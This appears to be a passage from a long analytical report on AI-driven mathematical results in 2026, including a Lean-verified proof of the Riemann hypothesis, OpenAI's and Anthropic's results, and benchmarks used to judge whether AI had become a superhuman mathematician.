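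In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with some of the models working entirely in natural language. This was the first clear sign that informal training was enough for hard problems. Research problems took longer. Alberto quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, as putting the models at about the level of a contest problem in January 2026, an estimate that was out of date four months later.

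### From one conjecture to ten

The table covers the main results of 2026 for which there is some account of how they came about.

| Result | System | What people did | Cost or time | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture disproved, May | Unreleased OpenAI model | Gave it the problem in an evaluation | Not stated | No role reported |
| Cycle double cover conjecture proved, July | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Wrote the prompt | About one hour | No role reported |
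| Jacobian conjecture disproved, July | Claude Fable 5 | Suggested the problem and ran the model | Not stated | Check within hours of the announcement |
| Ten results, August | Unreleased version of Astra | Chose problems, helped to write manuscripts | About $2,000 in tokens | Written after the arguments |
| Theorem on zeros of the zeta function, August | Unreleased version of Claude | Posed the problem and guided the work | Not stated | Written after the finding |
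| Several hundred results, October | Unreleased OpenAI model | Mostly wrote a single prompt | Not stated | Accompanies many of them |
| Riemann hypothesis proved, November | Claude, version not named | Alpöge chose and steered the approach | About six weeks | The only published form |

The unit-distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each point has four neighbours at distance 1, and each pair involves two points, so there are almost 2n pairs. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a grid point also has 12 others at distance 5, so shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 gives almost 6n pairs. Erdős found distances that give each point more and more such neighbours as the grid grows, but the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. In 1946 he conjectured that no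 arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a fixed power of n. According to Alberto, the result came from the company's usual evaluations, and OpenAI described it as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem in a subfield. Several mathematicians examined the construction and praised it in remarks published alongside the result.

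According to the cycle double cover conjecture, if a network of points joined by edges has no single edge whose removal would disconnect two parts of it, then some collection of closed loops passes along every edge exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, because each edge borders two faces. The conjecture was about 50 years old when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, produced a proof on 10 July. The model finished in one hour, although its prompt included an instruction to spend at least eight hours before giving up.

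Nine days later Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using a polynomial to calculate each entry. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near a point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Fable's map has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same point, so no map can undo it.

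Anyone with a computer algebra program can confirm this by taking derivatives and substituting the three points. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the result. The Lean check was quick and useful, but the result hardly depended on it. Finding the map was much harder than checking it, and Alberto reports that Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found it by brute force.

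Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem Fable worked on to Alpöge, who Roytburg notes had spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of calculation. An expert contributes by picking a problem where a counterexample may exist and the machine can test candidates. Alberto leaves this out when he writes that Fable worked alone.

OpenAI published its ten results on 1 August. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account of how they were produced. An internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, found the arguments. People then used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and "afterward, the model formalized each argument in a Lean certificate". This is the clearest statement from any laboratory that a model found its arguments before formalizing them in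 Lean.

One of the ten concerns colouring. Suppose every two people at a party are joined by a line in one of k colours. With two colours, any group of six must include three people whose connecting lines are all the same colour. With three colours, 17 people are needed to guarantee this. Astra proved that the number needed grows faster than cᵏ for every fixed c as k increases, which answered a question of Erdős. Other results improved the limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and showed that non-sofic groups exist.

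The $2,000 figure is what the tokens for the solutions would cost at the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. It excludes the cost of building Astra and, it seems, the cost of failed attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each. The ten solved problems are therefore only some of those the company tried, and the total is unknown.

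According to thezvi, Sol and Fable later proved that non-sofic groups exist, using their ordinary chat interfaces. That suggests the models didn't need an elaborate system in which Lean checked every step. But the later attempts had an advantage because whoever wrote the prompts already knew that a proof existed and what the answer was.

### Fluid equations, the October manuscripts and VP ≠ VNP

In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that solutions to several fluid equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the strategy, which Tao (2026) described. It builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly oscillating corrections. The slower part of the flow amplifies each correction until it dominates, and then the next one is added.

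People devised the plan of the proof, but Tao wrote that the arguments contained significant AI input and that the authors had spent weeks reworking them into an acceptable form. The authors had also formalized the arguments in Lean. They held back a related result, on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations, because the Lean verification had not finished.

OpenAI announced on the same day that its agents had solved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Torres's digest *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), the critics Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found a mismatch between OpenAI's Lean and written proofs. The mismatch means that the agents did more than transcribe the manuscript. They may have found another argument while working in Lean, or the written version may have departed from an argument they had already formalized. Without dated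 records of the work, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which.

In October OpenAI released so many results that mathematicians called the event "The Drop". OpenAI counted 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives the number as 706. The counts probably differ in part because OpenAI counted manuscripts and Quanta counted results, and several manuscripts can concern one result.

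Many of the October manuscripts came with Lean proofs. But on 12 November Kevin Buzzard pointed out that many of these proofs had not yet gone through the tests needed to show that the code proves the theorem in the title and does not exploit a bug in Lean. The manuscripts therefore cannot all be counted as established theorems.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced new results on fluids, this time without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved a breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Alpöge and Buckmaster alone also claimed one for Navier–Stokes. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the day's three announcements by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof came first, with a readable text and a Lean version. The Navier–Stokes paper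 came second. On 25 November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate that was still unreleased. The Riemann hypothesis result came last because it existed only in Lean.

Another November claim is VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard certain polynomials are to compute. The usual test case is the permanent, which resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. For the 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n table grows faster than every fixed power of n. One of OpenAI's ten August results gave a lower bound of about n⁴/log n for arithmetic formulas, a restricted way of doing the calculation. That is an advance on a hard problem, but it is far from ruling out every power of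 n. The claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP can count as evidence about methods only once outside experts have confirmed it and its authors have explained how they found it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Claude had already failed once to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In August Anthropic published a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function that came out of that attempt. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the work, according to a note in the paper, which lists Claude as its author (Claude 2026). Here too, the idea came before the formalization. Claude and Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, formalized the argument in Lean while Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied it.

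Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said in August that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. Alpöge says his work with Claude began on 6 October, less than two months later.

The hypothesis can be put as a statement about prime numbers. Let ψ(X) be the sum you get by adding log p for every power of a prime p up to X. For X = 10, the powers are 2, 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 and 7, so

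ψ(10) = 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7 = log 2520 ≈ 7.83.

By the prime number theorem, the ratio of ψ(X) to X approaches 1 as X grows. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a much tighter bound, that ψ(X) differs from X by at most a constant times √X · (log X)².

Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar problem in finite number systems. In simplified form, the method puts an upper limit on the number N of solutions to an equation. Stepanov constructs a polynomial of degree D that is zero m times over at each solution, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros when they are counted this way, so mN ≤ D, or N ≤ D/m. A larger m gives a tighter limit. But the definition of "zero m times over" uses derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

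The replacement for m was a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a function with one group of symmetries into a function with a different group, and each lift was supposed to replace one repeated zero. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

The accounts differ on who thought of chaining theta lifts. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) credits Claude. But in extracts quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that ideas from a simpler problem "led us" to try it, and he credits Claude by name only with the length of the chain. He says he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

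This was very different from most of OpenAI's October results. A specialist in number theory worked with the model for weeks, and he had probably learned something from its August attempt. Anthropic published what appears to be the log of failed approaches from August, which includes a "theta tower" with the verdict "no escape". The entry is too short to show whether it is related to the chain that worked in November.

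Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the dates from Alpöge's note. By 20 October, he and Claude were trying several approaches to the distribution of primes. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when they combined several methods, and a day later they had extended it to the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The extension does not cover the wider families of L-functions that people often include in the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

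On 20 November Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. He said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, though Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that he later said, perhaps not seriously, that the figure was a joke.

### What the Lean community checked

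*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof a day after the release. It used the four questions that Buzzard had set out on 12 November for any repository of AI-written Lean.

1. *Is the formal statement right?* Mathlib already contained one, which experts had vetted. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.
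2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib. This rules out a hidden change to a definition.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the export. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

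Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran and documented the tests. One independent checker took under 28 minutes and another took just over three minutes. He also found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the Riemann hypothesis as an assumption.

The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier wrote that this kernel was still checking the full export on the morning of 22 November. He added that it had already accepted every file separately, and that no check had rejected anything. The discrepancy hardly weakens the result, because four other kernels had accepted the whole export.

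The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved as of 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99 per cent confident in the proof. Defector reports that by 2 December people had cut the code to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 with extreme compression, and some Fields medallists were beginning to understand the proof.

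Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before the announcement, and Alpöge rejected the cynical explanation of the timing. The company's interests don't affect whether the theorem is true, since anyone can rerun the checkers, but they do matter for the account of how he and Claude found it, which rests on his word. *Claude face à Riemann*, on menow.fr, points out that the documents give no procedure that a member of the public could repeat with a Claude subscription.

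### Did Lean guide the search?

The length of the Riemann proof is one good reason to suspect that Lean did more than certify the finished argument. If Claude had written all 819,000 theorems and lemmas informally, with only a one-in-a-million chance of error in each, Kontorovich's method gives about a 44 per cent chance that every one was right. Language models make mistakes far more often than one time in a million, so something had to find the false steps before Claude built on them, and Lean is very good at this.

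The dates are also some evidence that Claude started formalizing before the proof was complete. When Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in August, it wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, or about 1.2 million a day. At that rate, 17.4 million lines would take almost 15 days, but less than five days passed between the breakthrough late on 15 November and the release. Claude either worked at least three times as fast or started early. If it started early, Lean was accepting and rejecting parts of the argument while Alpöge and Claude were still looking for the rest.

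Neither calculation is conclusive. Anthropic could have used many more agents than in August. The code shrank to less than a fiftieth of its size within two weeks, which means much of it was redundant and may have been quick to produce. Claude could also have formalized standard background theory in October, which would not have shown which approach to the hypothesis would work.

The evidence that formal checking came after the idea is more direct, though most of it concerns other results. OpenAI says explicitly that it formally checked its ten August results after finding them. The Lean versions of the Jacobian counterexample and of Claude's August theorem also came after the discoveries. In the Riemann case, Alpöge singles out three steps, which are a choice of setting, an analogy with Stepanov's method and a guess about the length of a chain. A mathematician could suggest any of these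 at a blackboard. Lean could not have tested them until somebody had defined the objects involved, and Alpöge's library had to supply every definition that Mathlib lacked.

Lean's feedback is also narrow, since it can reject a false step but can't show that a whole approach won't work. The August log contains many judgments about whole approaches, such as "no-go" and "no mechanism", which appear to come from informal reasoning.

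Alpöge and Claude probably found the route by informal reasoning, and Claude probably used Lean to check which parts of it held up, at least near the end. If so, this is the major result closest to what Szegedy predicted, since the proof may have been too long for anyone to assemble without a formal checker. It would still lack the central part of his mechanism, in which the system becomes a better mathematician by training on what the checker accepts. Nobody has reported that during those six weeks Anthropic retrained Claude on the lemmas Lean accepted.

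Formal mathematics may have contributed more earlier, while the laboratories were training their models. If many of the rewards came from checking proofs in Lean, the models could have learned from them to work with the care and persistence they now show in ordinary language. This is the best remaining argument that formal methods helped produce the results, but the published evidence can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

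MechMath comes closest to testing what Lean adds, since its Gemini model stayed the same. But the task was to write Lean proofs, so the experiment measured how much Lean helps a model write Lean. To learn whether Lean helps with discovery, a laboratory would have to train two otherwise identical models, one without any formal mathematics, and give both the same open problems in ordinary language. For the Riemann proof, researchers could settle much of the question with a dated log of Claude's work between 6 October and 16 November, by checking whether Claude changed direction after Lean rejected something.

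## Was there a superhuman AI mathematician by the end of 2026?

As of early December 2026, the answer depended on what "superhuman" means. AI systems could probably settle more problems from a broad list than any one person could. But nobody had shown that a machine could match the best specialists across most of mathematics, and people still explained most of the important results.

There are at least four definitions to choose from:

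- Szegedy's 2019 draft asks for a machine that reasons as well as the best people in most established domains of mathematics.
- Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggested in 2025 that it should be able to prove more theorems than people have.
- A machine might count as superhuman if it is more likely than any person to settle a typical open problem.
- The most demanding definition covers the whole job, including choosing questions, building theories and explaining results.

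### As good as the best people in most domains

FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests AI models on research problems that specialists have already solved. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. In July 2025 the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to a QbitAI report that month. Probably no mathematician could match that score alone, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model could have written a proof.

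The First Proof project tests AI systems' proofs. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, published ten questions from their own research for anyone to try and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that experts accepted about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model and six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent. Nobody verified how much help the systems received. Daniel Litt had expected publicly available models to solve two or three, and said ten would have surprised him very much.

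The organisers ran the next round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch*. They collected ten solved but unpublished problems from ten areas, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on public models for up to 30 minutes, and the models solved none. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to work on the problems without human help. Thirty specialists graded the results without knowing which system had written each proof. A proof with a small error could still pass if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without a further check.

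Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The contributors had also recorded how hard each problem had been for them, which allows a rough comparison:

| Problem | Human effort | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands | Richard Schwartz spent about four years, on and off, on the original conjecture | Three solved the variant by adapting his published proof |
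| Whether a randomly disturbed heat equation has at most one long-run equilibrium | Three specialists took four to five weeks | One solved it in a new way that impressed the referees |
| A limit on how maps can stretch four-dimensional boxes | Larry Guth spent a third of his working time on it for about two weeks | None made substantial progress |

The systems failed on the problem that had taken people the least effort of these three, so human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty. They did best when the literature contained something similar. Several solutions to Schwartz's problem reused his wording, sometimes line by line, without citing his paper.

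In June, Nature concluded that the systems had fallen short of top mathematicians. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best of them got six or seven problems basically right.

The scores were higher in October, when five systems attempted ten new problems with human proofs of up to twelve pages. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, ProofCouncil, an agent from an academic team that had also taken part in June, passed nine. GPT-6 Astra passed seven, and the other three passed four, three and none. The problems and the grading rules had changed, so the two rounds can't be used to measure a rate of improvement. Ten problems are also too few to rank the leaders, since a system that solves 70 per cent of such problems on average would score nine or ten about 15 per cent of the time.

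These tests are close to the comparison Szegedy had in mind, because they compare one machine with the right specialist for each problem. They favour the specialists because they include only problems that people had solved, but they also favour the machines because a twelve-page proof is a small part of what a leading mathematician produces.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far larger, but a number theorist guided the work. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many in the field see it as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone. The proof shows that such a team can outdo the best number theorists, but it is weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone.

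ProofCouncil's score of nine out of ten is the best evidence that machines were approaching Szegedy's standard. A firm verdict would need longer proofs and more problems, including several from each field. Szegedy's May interview about what was still missing came before the October and November results.

### More theorems than people have proved

Machines may already have passed Arora's test if every formal theorem and lemma counts. The Riemann proof alone contains about 819,000 of them, and according to Understanding AI, its 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written. But most of the 819,000 are tiny steps that no mathematician would call a theorem, so the raw count means very little.

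Humans were far ahead, however, in the number of publishable results. For one of its tests, Epoch AI gave models 476,000 pure mathematics papers from a single online archive, dated up to 2022. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts. Even if all of them were correct, they would equal about 0.15 per cent of the number of human papers in that collection.

Arora's wording is about what a machine can prove, so what machines have proved so far doesn't settle the question. OpenAI told Engadget that an average result took around three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). At three hours each, a company could produce many thousands more if it had enough suitable problems and the success rate held up. But a machine that could prove everything people have proved, and more, would also solve all the First Proof problems, which no system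 has done.

### The chance of settling an open problem

The list of problems solved in 2026 is long, but it can't show how often a machine succeeds. As Terence Tao said in his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Suppose one laboratory solves 20 of the 1,000 problems it tries, and another solves 20 of 40. If both announce only their solutions, their systems look equally good, although one succeeded 2 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent.

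*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the line and lists other gaps in the record. Companies often leave out the cost and the number of attempts. Outsiders can't tell how far an expert steered the search, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. According to Liu, researchers in the field said after OpenAI's August release that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

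Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester designed a test to fill most of these gaps. Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős. From the 652 listed as open, he chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, which gave 68 conjectures. Each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled it. The test works like this:

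1. The model receives the conjecture as a Lean statement and has to prove either that statement or its negation.
2. It works alone and offline, with Lean, other mathematical software and the 476,000 papers.
3. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.
4. A separate program accepts the result only if it proves exactly the original statement from Lean's standard axioms.

GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the researchers left it out of the score because its real cost of $405 was over the intended budget. Astra had been able to spend almost twice that budget because its prices were not yet public and the researchers had charged it at an older model's rates.

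That conjecture, which dates from 1931, is probably the oldest open problem Erdős left. Any two different selections from the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 have different sums. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same property, but their largest member is 8 instead of 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of a set of n such numbers can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For 3, 5, 6 and 7 that fraction is 7/16, and the best construction known before 2026 brought it down to about 0.22 for large n. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like, so the conjecture is false.

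The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget. It settled the disputed conjecture in two of four attempts, and two further conjectures in one of three attempts each. It settled the two from the official run every time, in six of six and four of four attempts. Altogether it settled five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts. It made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the others and settled none of them.

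A few other studies also report how many problems a system tried:

| Study | Problems tried | Settled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia on open Erdős problems, February | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| A formal proof-search agent (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7.4% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results claimed | About 9% |

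The problems differ greatly in difficulty, so the rates do not measure progress. Bloom picked the hardest he could find, while many of those in the earlier studies were obscure. The last figure is also the least reliable. About half of OpenAI's manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days the company withdrew three and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that OSVerify, an error-finding agent, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, though Liu works with the agent's developers and the mistakes may not be serious. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted by Engadget, advised people to treat claims that one prompt and one agent solved a problem as unverified until others can use the model.

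Requiring proofs in Lean may have made Astra look weaker than it is. A model can find a correct argument and then run out of money formalizing the standard theorems that Mathlib lacks. OpenAI's manuscripts did not have to be formalized in Lean.

Nobody has given the same 68 conjectures to mathematicians under the same limits, but the history of the problems allows a rough comparison. Specialists had worked on most of them for decades without settling them. A mathematician who spent three days on each would need about seven months and would be very unlikely to settle even one. Astra almost certainly did better on the whole list than any individual mathematician would have.

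The definition is stricter than that, because "any person" includes someone who has already spent ten years on the problem. Nobody can say whether Astra's 3 per cent chance of success in a day's work is better or worse than that person's chance over the next year without a record of how often specialists solve the problems they choose.

Until November, as thezvi points out, AI might have been solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. The solution of the Riemann hypothesis that month greatly weakened this objection. People had named it in advance as a test more often than any other problem, so it is much better evidence than a conjecture that became a test only after a machine had solved it. It is still one problem, though, and Anthropic hasn't published a list of the other famous problems its models have tried.

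### Choosing questions, building theories and explaining results

First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős both begin with a question that a person has chosen, so neither tests whether AI can work out what to prove. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving things, but they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can find them. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the key lemmas should say than to prove them.

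There are isolated signs of ability. Liu describes Pharos, an agent modelled on a research group, which found a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry after working on its own for 20 hours. GPT-6 Astra, the model it runs on, had failed to find one even with an expert's guidance. Liu also reports that Pharos created a framework that unified two problems. People who work on the agent chose these examples, so the reporting is selective, as it is in the laboratories' announcements.

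Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that several mathematicians said AI would not be good at building theories. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, replied that people had said the same about mathematics in general, and then about research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence was consistent with either a limit on AI's capacity for original ideas or no limit. Tsimerman's argument is a good reason not to rule out theory-building by machines, but it isn't evidence that they have already done so.

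How well AI explains results is easier to assess, because other people can read the explanations. Referees in the June round often complained that AI proofs covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. People have also written many of the explanations of the year's main results. Nine mathematicians explained the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, and Tao explained the Jacobian counterexample. Bloom wrote informal accounts of Astra's five Erdős solutions, which he regards as placeholders until experts can write proper papers. Unwire.hk reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo released a draft to help colleagues follow the method for the Riemann hypothesis.

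Part of the difficulty may be that AI systems prove things differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results cited in AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* with those cited in Thomas Heath's edition. The more complex the proof, the more likely the two were to differ. Readers have to do more work before they can use the ideas in an unfamiliar proof, even if it is a good one.

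William Thurston's early career shows what can happen when proofs come without enough explanation. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but was much less successful at communicating the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the subject, and it died out. Liu, who builds theorem-proving agents, believes that people who understand an AI proof and help others understand it contribute more than those who obtained it.

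Models can be good at explaining mathematics that people already understand. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a doctoral student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that he uses them to find the parts of an unfamiliar subject that he needs, instead of starting a 500-page textbook. Explaining a new 17-million-line proof would be harder.

### Where mathematicians disagree

Tsimerman said in July that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". He had just announced he was joining OpenAI's safety team, and said he wanted to use the publicity from his medal to direct people into AI safety. Even he was predicting such a machine rather than claiming that one already existed.

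Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, expected AI to help mathematicians instead of replacing them. People would come up with theories and ideas, and machines would fill in technical details. As the machines improved, he said, mathematicians would "redefine what are technical details". Deng and Tsimerman may disagree less about the machines than about the standard for judging them. Tsimerman compares them with what mathematicians do now, so a machine could pass his test and still leave mathematicians with plenty to do if they keep moving to work that machines can't yet do.

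Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, went further after the Riemann proof. In a post that CzechCrunch describes in *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*, he argued that models are now intelligent enough to far surpass people in every field, and that they mainly lack knowledge of particular fields and of how people work in them. The September test is some evidence against this in mathematics, because the models could consult a large library of papers and still failed on nearly all of the conjectures. In Wang's favour, the Riemann proof came two months later and may have used a stronger model. But it also took six weeks, an unknown amount of computing and Alpöge's guidance, so we can't tell from it which of these made the difference.

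Litt, who in January put the models at about the level of a contest problem, was much more cautious. In an interview with Epoch AI, he doubted that they had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percentage point or two. He said that in algebraic geometry they mostly searched the literature for something similar and added a step or two. He thought the biggest obstacle was their inability to handle long tasks, since they could not do anything that takes a person six months. But he said that high-quality mathematical research from models would not surprise him once they could do software projects of that size.

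Later results made much of that assessment out of date. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was not original research, but it was a very long task, so it removes much of the obstacle Litt considered biggest. His point about finding the right lemmas is harder to answer because nobody has measured that ability.

Bloom used to criticise people who measured AI by the problems on his website, because many were obscure and could be solved with small changes to known methods. Then AI solved three that were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers, including the unit-distance conjecture. He now calls those solutions a watershed for AI in research, but his new test still treats solving hard problems as only part of mathematics.

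Kontorovich has had to revise his expectations even more. In 2023 he dismissed an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as distant science fiction. In October 2026 OpenAI released a claimed proof of a weaker version, which says that the zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip next to the edge of the critical strip. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes his reaction: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". He compares the AI directly with the best mathematicians, but he was judging the importance of the result, and the claim was new when he wrote.

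Even Tao misjudged the pace. In October, Hindustan Times reports, he suggested that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Alpöge announced the proof the following month. A verdict on what machines could do at the end of 2026 may therefore be out of date within months, but the published evidence supports the following:

| Criterion | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
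| As good as the best people in most established domains | ProofCouncil passed 9 of 10 First Proof problems in October and GPT-6 Astra passed 7, but the human proofs were short and the sample small | Partly met |
| Able to prove more theorems than people have | Machines have written a vast number of formal lemmas but far fewer publishable results than people, and no system passed every First Proof problem | Not met, unless every formal lemma counts |
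| More likely than any person to settle a typical open problem | GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of 68 hard conjectures in single attempts and 5 over all attempts; probably ahead of any individual over the whole list, but untested against the best specialist on each problem | Partly met |
| Able to choose good questions | Both main tests supply the questions | Cannot be judged |
| Able to build theories | A few examples chosen by developers, and no agreed test | Cannot be judged |
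| Able to explain its results | Referees found the hardest steps poorly explained, and people wrote many of the main explanations | Not met |
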